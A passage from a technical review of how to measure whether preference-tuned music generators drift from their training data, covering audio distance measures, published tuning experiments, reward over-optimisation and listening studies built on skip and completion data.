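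Some newer measures need no reference set. Zhu, Chen and Li (2026), in *MuQ-Eval*, trained a predictor on expert ratings of clips from 31 generators. Its scores correlated with the ratings at 0.957 when averaged for each generator and at 0.838 for single clips. *InvFlowFD* (2026) also estimates musical quality without a reference set. Both measures predict appeal, but neither can show how far a generator is from its training data.

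A better way to choose a distance is to test it on changes of known size. The experimenter can replace 10% of the held-out songs with popular ones, then 20%, and so on, and check that the distance from the original set rises steadily. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) points out that people may not be able to hear a statistically significant difference in a distance, and this test helps with that problem too. In the one-dimensional example, replacing half the songs gives a distance of about 0.10 and replacing all of them gives 0.45. The tuned model's distance of 0.41 is therefore about the same as replacing 96% of the held-out songs.

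### Kernel distances

A kernel distance avoids the assumption that embeddings follow a bell curve. A kernel k is a formula that gives a number near 1 for two similar embeddings and near 0 for two very different ones. The squared maximum mean discrepancy is

MMD² = average k(g, g′) + average k(r, r′) − 2 × average k(g, r),

where g and g′ are different generated clips, and r and r′ are different reference clips. If both sets come from the same distribution, a generated clip is on average as similar to a reference clip as to another generated one, and the terms cancel. In the example, with a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the base model's distance from held-out data is about 0.003 and the tuned model's is 0.105.

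*KAD* (Chung et al., 2025) applies this idea to audio as the Kernel Audio Distance, which sets the kernel's width to the median distance between reference embeddings. Small samples do not inflate the distance on average, though a single estimate can be far from the true value, or negative. *KAD* also reports that the distance agrees more closely with listeners' judgements than FAD does.

Other studies have found the opposite. *Optimal Transport Audio Distance with Learned Riemannian Ground Metrics* (2026) found that, within categories of sound, FAD agreed better than KAD with listeners' ratings of generated sound effects. *Towards Evaluating Generative Audio* (2025) found that FAD agreed better than MMD with 66 listeners' scores for compressed recordings. Neither study used songs from music generators, and agreement with listeners is not the main requirement here.

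It is more important to know which changes a kernel can detect. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (2026) made controlled changes to embeddings of music, audio and images. KAD's standard kernel detected a contraction, in which all the embeddings move closer together, but the standard kernel for a similar image measure missed it in most runs. Since preference tuning may reduce a generator's variety, a kernel that misses contraction would be a poor choice.

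### Precision and recall

Precision and recall help to distinguish a generator that makes strange songs from one that makes only some of the usual kinds. Precision is the share of generated songs whose embeddings fall inside at least one sphere around a held-out song. Each sphere is centred on the held-out song's embedding and is just large enough to reach its fifth-nearest held-out neighbour. Recall is the share of held-out songs that fall inside at least one sphere built the same way from the generated songs.

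A generator will lose recall if it stops making ballads, though it may keep its precision, and it will lose precision if it produces noises unlike anything in the data. In the one-dimensional example, tuning would mainly reduce recall, because nearly all the tuned songs lie among the held-out ones.

A single unusual recording can inflate precision because its nearest neighbours are far away, which makes its sphere very large. A variant called density counts how many spheres contain each generated song, which reduces the influence of any one sphere. Another variant, coverage, is the share of held-out songs whose sphere contains at least one generated song.

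Precision has performed badly on music. Huang and colleagues tested these measures on four kinds of gradual change: added noise, wrong notes, weaker continuity and less variety. Recall's average rank correlation with the true amount of change was 0.84, compared with 0.29 for both precision and density. Precision and density did poorly even when the reference set was the unchanged version of the same music. If a tuned generator's precision falls, the experimenter should listen to the songs outside the spheres before concluding that they are unlike real music.

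### Classifiers that try to spot generated songs

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell generated songs from held-out ones. The experimenter trains it on half of each set and tests it on the other half. With 500 test songs from each set, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

*Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) points out that a result near 50% may mean that the generator reproduces the data well or that the classifier failed to learn. The experimenter can check by training the same classifier to separate held-out songs from slightly altered copies of other held-out songs. If it fails there too, its failure on the generated songs is not evidence of good imitation.

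Very high accuracy can be equally uninformative. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) found that tests on raw pixels separated real from generated images almost perfectly, so the experiments used features from a pretrained network instead. In music, a classifier may succeed by detecting faint traces of the generator's codec. It will then distinguish both the base model's and the tuned model's output from real recordings, so its accuracy won't reveal the effect of tuning. Passing the held-out recordings through the same codec first removes most of this difference.

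The classifier can also show which songs the generator makes too rarely. If it gives a song a probability p of being real, and the two training sets were the same size, then p/(1 − p) estimates how common that kind of song is in the data relative to the generator's output. A probability of 0.9 means the generator makes such songs about one-ninth as often as they appear in the data. Listening to the songs with the most extreme ratios may reveal a specific change, such as missing slow introductions, that a single distance would not show.

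### A procedure for measuring drift

The developers should set aside the held-out songs before training starts. They should keep all of an artist's songs on the same side of the split, and remove covers and remixes that would connect the two sides. Otherwise a generator that has memorised songs may seem to imitate new ones well. The same precautions apply to any smaller corpus used for fine-tuning. Measuring the distance from an equal number of training songs also helps, because a generator that is much closer to those than to held-out songs is probably copying.

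Next, the base model and the tuned model should each generate one song from the description of each held-out song. If the prompts ask mainly for jazz and the held-out songs are mostly rock, much of the distance will come from the prompts. The generated and held-out clips should also have the same length, loudness and file format, because differences in these can add to the distance too.

The distance between two sets of real songs provides a baseline. When Kilgour and colleagues compared undamaged music with their reference set, FAD was 0.2, not zero. A small part of that may reflect a real difference between the sets, but FAD is also biased upwards because it uses estimated means and covariances. If two sets of n embeddings come from the same distribution, the squared distance between their sample means averages 2 tr(Σ)/n. If each embedding has 128 independent components with a variance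 of 1, this is 2.56 with 100 embeddings in each set and about 0.26 with 1,000. The covariance term adds further bias.

Retkowski and colleagues' distance also grew as the sample shrank. Random samples of 1,000, 500 and 100 pieces from a piano collection had distances of 0.28, 1.62 and 11.14 from the whole collection. Even these figures are too low to serve as a baseline for held-out songs, because the samples were part of the collection they were compared with.

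The experimenter should therefore use the same number of songs for the base model, the tuned model and the real-music baseline. Gui and colleagues found that the bias also differs between generators and between encoders. They suggest calculating FAD at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite sample. This is a useful extra check, but a straight line fitted to noisy estimates can't make up for having too few songs.

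No encoder captures everything, so the measurement should be repeated with several encoders trained on different tasks, such as labelling sounds, matching audio with text, and predicting missing parts of music. If the tuned model is further from held-out data than the base model under every encoder, the finding doesn't depend on any one of them. If the encoders give conflicting results, the controlled changes described above may show what each one responds to.

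Bootstrap intervals measure how much the result depends on the particular songs. The experimenter draws prompts at random with replacement, takes both models' songs for those prompts, resamples the held-out songs, and recalculates the difference between the two distances. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms an interval. Resampling biases each distance upward because repeated songs leave fewer distinct ones, so the difference between the models is more trustworthy than either distance alone.

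The experimenter should resample whole songs. Huang and colleagues point out that some software cuts long recordings into pieces and treats each piece as a separate example. Pieces of one song resemble each other, so treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. Even a correct interval omits variation between training runs, which the experimenter can estimate only by tuning the model more than once.

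### When the training data are secret

Without the training data, people outside the company can't calculate a generator's distance from held-out examples of it, but they can compare the generator's songs with several public collections. They also need to measure the distances between those collections, because two sets of human music can be very far apart. Retkowski and colleagues got a distance of 335 between two collections that both supposedly contained classical piano. When five musicians listened to ten pieces from one of the collections, they agreed that only one piece was clearly classical piano. Outsiders should therefore listen to their reference sets as well as to the generator's songs.

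Relative distances are more useful than absolute ones here. Grachten and Nistal (2025), in *Accompaniment Prompt Adherence*, wanted to know whether a generated part, such as a bass line, fits the rest of a song. They compared its distance from correctly matched parts with its distance from the same parts paired at random. An outsider could do the same with popular songs and a random sample of the same catalogue:

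score = ½ + (FAD from random songs − FAD from popular songs) / (2 × FAD between random and popular songs).

Random songs score 0 and popular songs score 1. If the held-out data in the example serve as the random sample, the base model scores 0.17 and the tuned model 0.93.

A score of 0.93 is no evidence of engagement optimisation if the company may have trained the generator on hits. A score well above 1 would be more interesting, because faithful imitation of popular songs should not go beyond them. A generator with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4 would score 2, because it differs from the popular songs as much as they differ from the random ones, and in the same direction. Reward training could cause this, but so could strong guidance or a training set of bigger hits than those in the outsider's sample.

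Grachten and Nistal treat values below 0 or above 1 as numerical errors and clip them. Their reasoning relies on the triangle inequality, which FAD need not satisfy because it is a squared distance. For songs, clipping would throw away the most informative scores.

The choice of catalogue still affects the result. Grachten and Nistal also scored parts from real songs, including some altered so that they no longer fitted. When the reference examples came from a different collection, scores were generally lower and differed less between parts that fitted and those that did not. The outsider should therefore repeat the calculation with several catalogues, and give more weight to the change in score between two versions of the same generator than to either version's score.

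## Checking whether appeal rises as outputs leave the training distribution

Distance from held-out data measures how far a generator's songs are from real ones, but not whether people like them. To test whether appeal rises with distance, the experimenter has to measure both on the same songs and plot one against the other.

### Plotting appeal against distance

The plot shows appeal against distance from held-out data. Both measurements come from songs that every version of the generator makes for the same prompts. Two paths start at the base model. One follows checkpoints saved during tuning, and the other follows the base model at other temperatures and guidance strengths.

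The second path is the decoding control described earlier. If the tuned checkpoints lie on this path, the developers could have got the same result without tuning. If they lie above it, tuning produced more appeal than the untuned generator can reach at that distance.

In the earlier example with three types of song, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduced the mean reward from 0.70 to 0.45. If the base model imitates its data perfectly, this change moves it 0.057 nats from the data. Training on the reward until the model reaches the same divergence raises the mean reward to about 0.97, so distance from the data alone could not distinguish reward training from a lower temperature.

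Appeal and distance can each rise or fall, which gives four combinations.

| Appeal | Distance from data | Most natural reading | Main rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Tuning favoured things that people like and the data rarely contain | The generator imitated a different, more popular corpus |
| Rises | Falls | The generator became a better imitator of good examples | A reward repaired the base model's faults |
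| Falls | Rises | Tuning exploited the reward model's mistakes or damaged the generator | The judges have different tastes from the people whose choices trained the reward |
| Falls | Falls | The generator copied dull examples more faithfully | Further training undid an earlier round of optimisation |

A single tuning run can pass through more than one row. Suppose an encoder gives each song one number. Held-out songs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and songs from a weak base model have a mean of −0.3 with the same spread. Listeners prefer higher numbers, so reward training moves the model's mean from −0.3 to 0 and then to 0.5. Appeal rises throughout, but the Fréchet distance from the held-out songs falls from 0.09 to 0 and then rises to 0.25. An experimenter who stopped when the mean reached 0 would conclude that the generator had only learned to imitate better.

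### Twenty rewards for one generator

The closest existing experiment is in *DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025). They started with a base model trained on 3,600 hours of licensed instrumental music and tuned separate copies of it on 20 rewards. One reward was an aesthetics score from a predictor they had trained on 2,301 human ratings. Sixteen were versions of Fréchet audio distance (FAD), which reward the generator for sounding like a reference set. They also measured the outputs' distance from a held-out part of the licensed collection, although only 800 of the 2,185 test prompts came from there.

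During tuning, the generator makes two clips for each prompt. If the reward scores single clips, the higher-scoring clip becomes a positive example and the other a negative one. If the reward is the distance between a whole set of clips and a reference set, it doesn't show which clips helped. The program therefore starts with the better of two batches and goes through the prompts one at a time, swapping the two clips for a prompt whenever that brings the better batch closer to the reference. Training then moves the generator towards the positive examples and away from the negative ones.

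Most results are win rates, the share of prompts for which the tuned model's clip scored better than the base model's. Both models start from the same random noise, which removes one source of chance differences. The copy tuned on aesthetics won 85.2% of comparisons on predicted aesthetics and between 54.9% and 58.9% on per-song FAD, depending on the encoder and the reference set. Predicted appeal therefore rose, and the typical clip moved slightly closer to real music.

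However, per-song FAD is a poor guide to drift because it compares the pieces of one song with an entire collection, which favours songs near the middle of that collection. Suppose that an encoder's numbers for the pieces have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the collection, but a standard deviation of only 0.3 within each song. A song whose pieces average m then has a per-song FAD of m² + 0.49. Real songs score 1.40 on average, because m varies from song to song. A generator that made the same song with m = 0 every time would score 0.49, and so appear closer to the collection than the average real song. FAD computed over whole sets of songs would rank the two correctly, giving 0.49 for the generator's songs and zero for the real ones.

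Something like this may have happened to the aesthetics-tuned generator. In an appendix, Bai and colleagues calculated both distances for a copy tuned on the same score with a slightly different loss. Its average per-song FAD fell from 0.947 to 0.920, but its FAD as a set rose from 0.106 to 0.116. The rise is small, given that two collections of human music in the study were about 0.1 apart, and it has no confidence interval. Even so, the result is better described as more predicted appeal with perhaps a little drift than as more appeal without drift.

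The aesthetics predictor may partly reward resemblance to the licensed music. Its training data included 119 human recordings from that collection, which had a mean rating of 3.97 out of 5, compared with 3.28 for clips generated from captions in the same collection.

Those ratings also suggest why imitation alone could raise appeal. If people prefer the real recordings to generated ones, they should like a generator's output more as it gets closer to the recordings. The copy tuned to reduce per-song FAD, with the generator's own audio compressor as the encoder, lowered it on 93.9% of prompts and won on predicted aesthetics 78.3% of the time. Training reinforced high-scoring outputs, but the reward measured similarity to existing music and used no human ratings.

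### When two encoders give opposite answers

Tuning on the rewards based on whole-set FAD produced nearly every combination of appeal and distance. The table below gives win rates against the base model, so 50% means no change. In the two right-hand columns, a win means the tuned model was closer to held-out licensed music. Written descriptions could serve as a reference set because CLAP places text and audio in the same space.

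| Reference set and encoder in the reward | Predicted aesthetics | Closer, by the compressor | Closer, by CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed music, CLAP | 58.3% | 61.5% | 73.5% |
| Licensed music, compressor | 51.4% | 70.5% | 1.0% |
| Captions of the licensed music, CLAP | 68.8% | 88.2% | 2.1% |
| Descriptions by a language model, CLAP | 64.6% | 8.3% | 1.3% |
| Captions of a public collection, CLAP | 41.4% | 1.2% | 6.2% |

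In the first row, predicted appeal rose and distance fell. In the second and third rows, distance fell when measured with the compressor but rose when measured with CLAP, so the choice of encoder determines whether the outputs appear to imitate the training data more closely or drift away from it.

The fourth row is the most useful for interpreting drift. Bai and colleagues tuned this copy towards 870 music descriptions written by a language model. The songs' predicted aesthetics improved, and the songs moved away from the licensed music under both encoders. The reward contained no ratings, choices or listening behaviour, so a rise in both appeal and distance isn't enough to show that a model was optimised for engagement.

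These win rates measure how consistently a distance changed, not how much it changed. Bai and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of 40 clips and counted how often the tuned model's distance was lower. In the first row, the average distance fell only from 0.214 to 0.207. Because the subsets come from the same pool of clips, a win rate of 1% isn't equivalent to a 1% significance level.

Audio preparation alone can change an encoder's embeddings. When Bai and colleagues prepared the same public recordings for CLAP in two ways, changing the loudness adjustment and how they cut up each song, the resulting embeddings were about 0.07 apart. That is more than half the distance between the two collections of human music. Audio from the base model and all its tuned versions therefore needs to be prepared identically.

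### What listeners thought of the tuned music

Bai and colleagues tested two of the tuned models with 21 listeners. For each model, every listener compared 20 pairs of equally loud clips, one from the base model and one from the tuned model, without knowing which was which. Listeners preferred the aesthetics-tuned model to the base model 60.2% of the time, and the model tuned on per-song FAD 61.0% of the time.

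Both results are well above 50%, and the lower limits of the 95% confidence intervals are about 56% and 57%. The second result is strong evidence that a generator can gain appeal by moving towards existing music, with no preference data at all. (The encoder and the choice of licensed music still mattered. Using the public collection as the reference barely changed predicted aesthetics.)

The human win rates are much lower than the predicted rates of 85.2% and 78.3%. Bai and colleagues suggest that the aesthetics-tuned model overfitted to the predictor. This is plausible, since the model's scores clustered around 0.9 and the predictor's own training clips rarely scored above 1. But the two models' human results differ by only three judgements out of 420, which is too few to show that either model is better.

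The clips were also just five seconds long. A listener can judge the sound of an instrument in that time, but probably not whether a melody develops or a song becomes tiresome. The test therefore measures immediate preference, which may have little to do with whether someone would play a whole song.

### One reward model, two directions of drift

*Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparently clear case of appeal rising while distance falls. The researchers tuned FluxAudio-S, a small open generator, using the TuneJury reward model. On 100 prompts, the mean TuneJury score rose from −0.39 to +0.53, while Fréchet audio distance (FAD), computed with CLAP, fell from 0.60 to 0.42.

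These figures match those in the paper and on its project page, but the pipeline did more than train on a reward. In the first stage, Kim, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the generator with a TuneJury score as an extra input, so they could later request high-scoring music. This resembles the "5 stars" prompt discussed earlier. In the second stage, they generated clips, ranked them by TuneJury score combined with how well they matched the prompt, and fine-tuned on the top tenth. A short preference-tuning stage came last and had no measurable effect.

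Adding the score as an input lowered FAD by 0.025 to 0.040, and fine-tuning on the top tenth lowered it by another 0.036. Together they account for less than half of the total fall of 0.18. Much of the rest may have come from ordinary fine-tuning in the first stage, which is imitation.

The appeal measurement is also circular, because TuneJury supplied both the training signal and the final scores, and the study has no listening test. The study's choice of reference set also makes a fall in distance more likely. The reference songs have the highest average TuneJury score of seven large music collections, at +1.18. A generator starting at −0.39 would probably have to move towards songs like these to raise its score, at least at first.

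*TuneJury* includes a simpler experiment with the same generator, reward model and 706 reference songs. In each round, the generator made 900 clips, nine for each of 100 prompts, then trained for 5,000 steps on the 90 highest-scoring ones, with no outside music. The experiment measures distance with MAD, the cluster-based measure.

| Version of the generator | Mean TuneJury score | MAD from the reference songs |
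|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.26 | 1.76 |
| One round, low learning rate | −0.10 | 2.05 |
| One round, medium learning rate | +0.11 | 2.04 |
| One round, high learning rate | +0.15 | 2.43 |
| Two rounds, low learning rate | −0.22 | 2.59 |
| Three rounds, low learning rate | −0.43 | 2.74 |

Here the score and the distance both rose in the first round, the opposite of what Kim, Lee and colleagues found. Differences in the training data or in the distance measure could explain this, since one distance used CLAP and the other MERT. Calculating both distances for both tuned generators would help settle the question.

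After three rounds, the score was lower than the base model's although the distance was still growing, so a growing distance did not guarantee even predicted appeal. *TuneJury* suggests that this happened because each round selected clips from an increasingly narrow generator. The experiment tested each version on the 100 prompts it had trained on, so results on new prompts might be worse.

### Choosing among finished clips

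It is possible to raise a reward without training the generator at all, by making N clips for each prompt and keeping the one that scores highest. The KL divergence of this procedure from the untuned generator is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N,

which is zero when N is 1 and about 2.5 nats when N is 32. Increasing N therefore gives a series of steps away from the base model with a known limit on each step's size.

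*TuneJury* applied this to four generators, with up to 32 clips per prompt. The score rose every time N doubled, which was almost guaranteed because the program chose the clips by that score. The distances were less predictable. For MusicGen-medium, which started fairly close to the reference songs, FAD with CLAP fell from 0.41 to 0.37, but FAD with MERT rose from 3.9 to 4.6. For ACE-Step, which started much further away, FAD with CLAP fell from 0.73 to 0.58 and FAD with MERT fell from 6.4 to 3.9.

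The results were similar when the experimenters left the generators' weights alone and adjusted only the random noise from which each clip starts. TangoFlux's score rose from a very low −0.98 to +0.58, and its distance (MAD) fell from 4.26 to 2.05. Stable Audio Open Small began with a better score and a much smaller distance. Its score rose from +0.16 to +0.40, but its distance increased from 1.07 to 1.57.

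Weak generators seem to approach real music as their scores rise, while stronger ones are more likely to move away from it, as the example with a weak base model would lead us to expect. Researchers should therefore report the base model's initial quality with each comparison. The evidence is limited, however, because it comes from six generators and small samples, with only 30 prompts for Stable Audio Open Small.

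### More distance in image generation

In *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four preference methods, including their own, DDSPO. They measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, the image measure on which FAD is based, for 30,000 images generated from the captions of MS-COCO, a standard collection of photographs. The distance was 13.05 for the base model and between 16.39 and 18.28 for the four tuned versions.

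Their scores on GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts, rose from 0.42 to between 0.48 and 0.50. People may value a closer match, but GenEval doesn't measure appeal. Kim, Lyu and colleagues also tested predicted aesthetics, but they used different base models and didn't report distances for them in the same comparison, so we can't combine the two experiments into one plot.

A program created the preference data, again without human judgements, by deleting 40% to 70% of the words in each prompt. Training treated the image made from the full prompt as better than the one made from the shortened prompt. This method is closer to the experiment with real and damaged tunes than to tuning on users' choices.

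Kim, Lyu and colleagues attribute part of the increased distance to a mismatch between training and test data. Their 200,000 training prompts came from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts by Stable Diffusion users, while the test compared the generator's images with photographs from MS-COCO. A generator recently fine-tuned on prompts for fantasy art might well produce less convincing everyday photographs, even if it had learned no preferences. One control would be to fine-tune another copy on only the preferred images and see whether its distance rises by as much.

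DDSPO had both the best GenEval score and the smallest increase in distance of the four methods. We would expect the opposite ordering if drift simply resulted from following prompts better. The earlier experiment on images from companies' tweets is closer to the joint test because it measured predicted engagement and distance for the same models, though it had no human judges. Reward training slightly raised both measures.

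### Drift from the base model

Developers can also measure drift from the base model's outputs instead of from real data, and penalise it during training. A KL penalty compares the probabilities that the tuned and base models assign to each output, while distribution-based regularisation compares whole sets of outputs. In a simple version of the second method, each model generates a batch of songs, and the penalty grows with the distance between the two batches.

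Measuring distance from the base model isolates the effect of tuning. Faults that the base and tuned models share, such as traces of the same codec, largely cancel out, and the experimenter doesn't need the original training data. But this distance doesn't show whether tuning moved the outputs closer to real music or further from it.

In the example used earlier to explain FAD, the base model's songs had a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.95. Suppose one tuned model has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the same as the held-out songs, and another has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.9. Both are 0.0125 from the base model, but the first is zero from the held-out songs and the second is 0.05 from them. A penalty based on distance from the base model would be the same for both.

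Researchers sometimes describe realistic outputs as lying on a manifold, a thin region within the space of all possible sounds or images. Manifold drift means leaving that region. *TuneJury* argues that a reward for single clips makes drift likely because the reward does not refer to the distribution of real music. A penalty for diverging from the base model slows drift, but if the base model already makes songs outside the region, it also slows their correction.

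A term that scores the whole set of clips can protect variety, which single-clip scores ignore. Bai and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many completely different clips a set is equivalent to. Tuning on per-song FAD reduced the score by 17.7% on average, while tuning on whole-set FAD reduced it by 3.2%. In another run, they alternated at random between the Vendi score and the aesthetics score, and both improved.

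The most informative plot therefore uses two distances, one from the base model and one from held-out data. If a tuned model has moved far from its base but no further from held-out data, it has probably shifted towards one part of the data or corrected the base model's errors. If it has moved away from both, imitation of that data is a much less likely explanation. *DRAGON* has what this plot requires, since the researchers kept the base model and generated all the clips from the same prompts and noise, but they reported distances only from reference sets.

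### When the predicted score keeps rising

All of this assumes that the vertical axis measures appeal. But a reward model's score can keep rising while people's opinion of the output falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human judgements at every step would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on labels from the large one, optimised text to score well on the smaller models, and then scored that text with the large model. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score typically rose at first and then fell.

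They found simple formulas for the large model's score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain from choosing the best of N outputs is roughly

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the gain is roughly d(α − β log d). The first term represents real improvement and the second the growing cost of the reward model's mistakes.

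With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula peaks at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 nats, and returns to zero at d = 4. Reaching the peak by choosing among finished songs would take about 150 candidates per prompt. A test with 32 candidates would not reveal the later decline, because the true gain would still be rising.

For music, we have only scattered points on these curves. Listeners preferred the aesthetics-tuned *DRAGON* model and the version of MusicLM tuned on user choices less often than each model's predictor implied. They still preferred both to the base models, so the gap does not show that appeal had begun to fall. To see a fall, the researchers would have needed ratings of later checkpoints too. *TuneJury*'s repeated rounds failed in a different way, because the predicted score itself collapsed.

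Predictors also go out of date. On a public test of musical preferences, TuneJury matched 72% of people's choices. On choices made in February and March 2026, after its training data ended, it matched about 54%, and in April about 64%. The fall may be partly because newer generators are more evenly matched, and the share of undecided votes suggests that people also found some of the comparisons difficult. But a tuned generator is also new, and it may produce songs unlike those on which the predictor learned to match people's choices.

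TuneJury has a related problem with real music. In a set of clips from four generators and a human collection, people gave the human music the highest ratings for musicality, but TuneJury ranked it third. If an experimenter included held-out songs on the plot and scored them with TuneJury, a generator could appear to have surpassed its training data even when people would rate the held-out songs higher.

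The final measure of appeal therefore has to come from people whose earlier choices did not train the reward model. These listeners should hear songs from several checkpoints, from the base model under different decoding settings, and from the held-out data, mixed together without labels. The experimenter should choose the checkpoints in advance by their distance from the base model. Choosing the ones with the best predicted scores, or the ones that sound best to the research team, would hide the point at which appeal begins to fall.

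### What a rise in both appeal and distance supports

If listeners prefer each successive checkpoint, every encoder places it further from held-out data, and no decoding setting makes the base model as appealing at the same distance, there is good evidence that faithful imitation of that data doesn't fully explain the tuned generator's appeal. If the developers also added no new music during tuning, imitation of a different corpus is an unlikely explanation too.

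A rise in appeal outside the training distribution is weaker evidence about what the developers were trying to improve. In *DRAGON*, predicted appeal also rose in a copy of the generator that learned from a language model's descriptions, without any preference data. A reward for clean sound might have the same effect if the original recordings were noisy. To link the rise to listeners' choices, the experimenter needs to compare the generator with one tuned on shuffled choices, at the same distance from the base model. To link it to engagement, the experimenter needs to base the reward on listeners' behaviour and show that the behaviour becomes more frequent.

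Optimisation can also raise appeal without moving outputs further from the training data, most obviously when the reward favours qualities that good examples in the data already have. *TuneJury* scored 106,401 tracks from the Free Music Archive, giving the most-played tenth an average of +0.08 and the least-played tenth an average of −1.41. A generator tuned on those scores might move towards popular songs already in its training data, and its distance from the whole archive could fall at first if the base model made too few songs like them.

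Sometimes the change is real but too small to detect. In the example with three types of song, reward training raised the mean reward by more than a third at a divergence of only 0.057 nats. Sampling error could easily hide a change that small in an FAD calculated from a hundred songs. Tuning may also change something that the encoder doesn't capture, such as where the chorus comes.

A company that trained its generator to raise completion rates could therefore publish an accurate plot in which appeal rises and distance stays flat. The plot would show that its songs still resemble the chosen reference set by the chosen measure, but it would not rule out training on completion rates. The company could provide much more direct evidence by releasing its reward data and training records.

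## Listening experiments with ratings, skips and return visits

If developers trained a generator to stop people skipping in the first 30 seconds, its songs should improve most in that part. There is no particular reason to expect this pattern from a generator that learned from good songs. To look for the difference, experimenters can give people whole songs and a skip button, and record whether and when they skip.

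### Setting up the study

The experimenter starts with several hundred held-out human songs that hardly anyone knows, and writes a description of each. The base model and the tuned model each make a full-length song from every description. For each description, a listener gets the human song, the base model's or the tuned model's, chosen at random. The order of the playlist is also random.

The player works like a streaming app, but it shows no titles, artists or cover art that might give away the source. It plays everything at the same loudness, because people can easily mistake a slightly louder recording for a better one. Sessions should last a fixed time, not a fixed number of songs, so that bored participants can't finish early by skipping everything.

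| Measure | Definition | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Skip rate | Share of plays that the listener cuts short by moving to another song | Depends on how early a skip has to come to count |
| Time to skip | Seconds from the start of the song to the skip | Does not exist for songs that people finish |
| Completion | Share of plays that reach the end | People cut off fade-outs, so 95% of the song may be a better limit |
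| Replay | Share of songs that the same listener chooses again within a week | Some songs need several hearings |
| Return after a week | Share of listeners who open the player again, without a reminder, 7 to 13 days after their first session | Gives only one result per listener |

A mixed playlist can't be used to compare the sources on return visits, because a listener who comes back has heard songs from all three. This comparison requires a second group of listeners, each of whom gets a station with songs from only one source.

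If listeners rate a song only when it ends, those who disliked it most will already have skipped it without rating it. The experimenter can avoid this by holding a separate session with the skip button disabled, so that everyone hears each song to the end before rating it.

### Survival curves for time to skip

A song that someone finishes has no skip time, and leaving those plays out would discard the most successful ones. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. Their solution, a survival curve, also works for songs. The curve S(t) estimates the share of plays that listeners have not skipped by time t:

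S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ).

The product runs over every moment up to t at which anyone skipped. For each moment, dᵢ is the number of skips and nᵢ is the number of plays still going just before it.

Suppose that 1,000 people start a song and 250 skip it in the first five seconds, so the curve falls to 0.75. Then 50 phones lose their connection. Of the 700 people still listening, 140 (20%) skip before 30 seconds, and the curve falls to 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. Counting the lost connections as skips would have given 0.56.

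The method assumes that interruptions have nothing to do with the song. This is probably true of lost connections, but people may close an app because they are fed up with what it is playing. The analysis is therefore worth repeating with closed apps counted as skips.

The hazard is the rate at which the remaining listeners skip at each point in a song. The experimenter can plot it for the base and tuned models to see where the two differ.

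### When people skip

Montecchio, Roy and Pachet (2020) report in *The skipping behavior of users of music streaming services* that Spotify users skip a quarter of songs within five seconds and finish only about half. The figures come from a 2014 analysis, and the researchers found similar results when they repeated it on plays from August 2018.

Each song also has its own pattern of skips. Montecchio and colleagues collected over 3 billion skips of 100 popular songs and plotted when people skipped each one. They took one day's plot for a song and searched for the most similar plots. On a scale where 1 means that the same song's plots from other days always ranked first, the search scored 0.886, compared with 0.014 for a random order. Plots of the same song from different countries matched even better. The search ignored the first five seconds, so the early rush of skips does not explain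 the result.

The bumps in these plots tend to come about 3.5 seconds after a change of section, such as a move from verse to chorus. Montecchio and colleagues suggest that listeners need this time to realise they have had enough and press the button. A generator trained to prevent skips might therefore learn to make its section changes less noticeable, whether or not this improves the songs. The experimenter can check for this by comparing the hazard just after section changes in songs from the base and tuned models.

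### What else causes a skip

Skip rates depend heavily on how a skip is defined. Brost, Mehrotra and Jehan (2019), in *The Music Streaming Sessions Dataset*, released 160 million Spotify sessions with several grades of skip, from songs people played "very briefly" to songs they almost finished. *Enhancing Sequential Music Recommendation with Negative Feedback-informed Contrastive Learning* (2024) reports that about 50% of plays in its sample of these sessions were skips. Seshadri and Knees (2023), in *Leveraging Negative Signals with Self-Attention for Sequential Music Recommendation*, ignored late skips and reported a rate of about 15% in their sample. In data from 2005 to 2009, before streaming became the main way to listen, the rate was 0.8%. An experiment should therefore state how many seconds into a song a skip still counts and, if possible, publish the whole survival curve.

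How a play begins can predict a skip better than the song itself. Meggetto and colleagues (2023), in *Why People Skip Music?*, trained a program to predict skips in the Spotify sessions. It was 77% accurate on the first song it had to predict. Accuracy fell to 48% when they removed the information about how each play began, such as whether the previous song had finished or the listener had pressed the forward button. Removing all the information about the song being played, such as its tempo and length, made no difference.

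That finding doesn't contradict Montecchio and colleagues, who studied at what point in a song people skip rather than whether they skip it. A list of features like tempo also leaves out most of what makes a song good or bad. But the finding suggests that people get into a mood for skipping, so one bad song in an experiment may make them more likely to skip the next one. If the order is random, this affects base and tuned songs equally often, so the comparison is fair. It may still understate how much less people would skip if every song in the session came from the better generator.

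People also skip songs they like. Meggetto and colleagues give the example of someone who has just heard the song elsewhere. In their analysis, people skipped more when listening to their own collections, where they had presumably chosen the songs, than when listening to radio or personalised playlists.

Researchers who build recommender systems, the programs that choose what to play next, treat a skip as weaker evidence of dislike than an explicit dislike. In *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization*, Mei, Bembom and Ehmann (2024) used data from Pandora, an internet radio service, in which skips outnumbered thumbs-down by 13 to 1. To find an example of a song that a user didn't want, their program looked first for a thumbs-down from the same day and station, and used a skip only if there was none.

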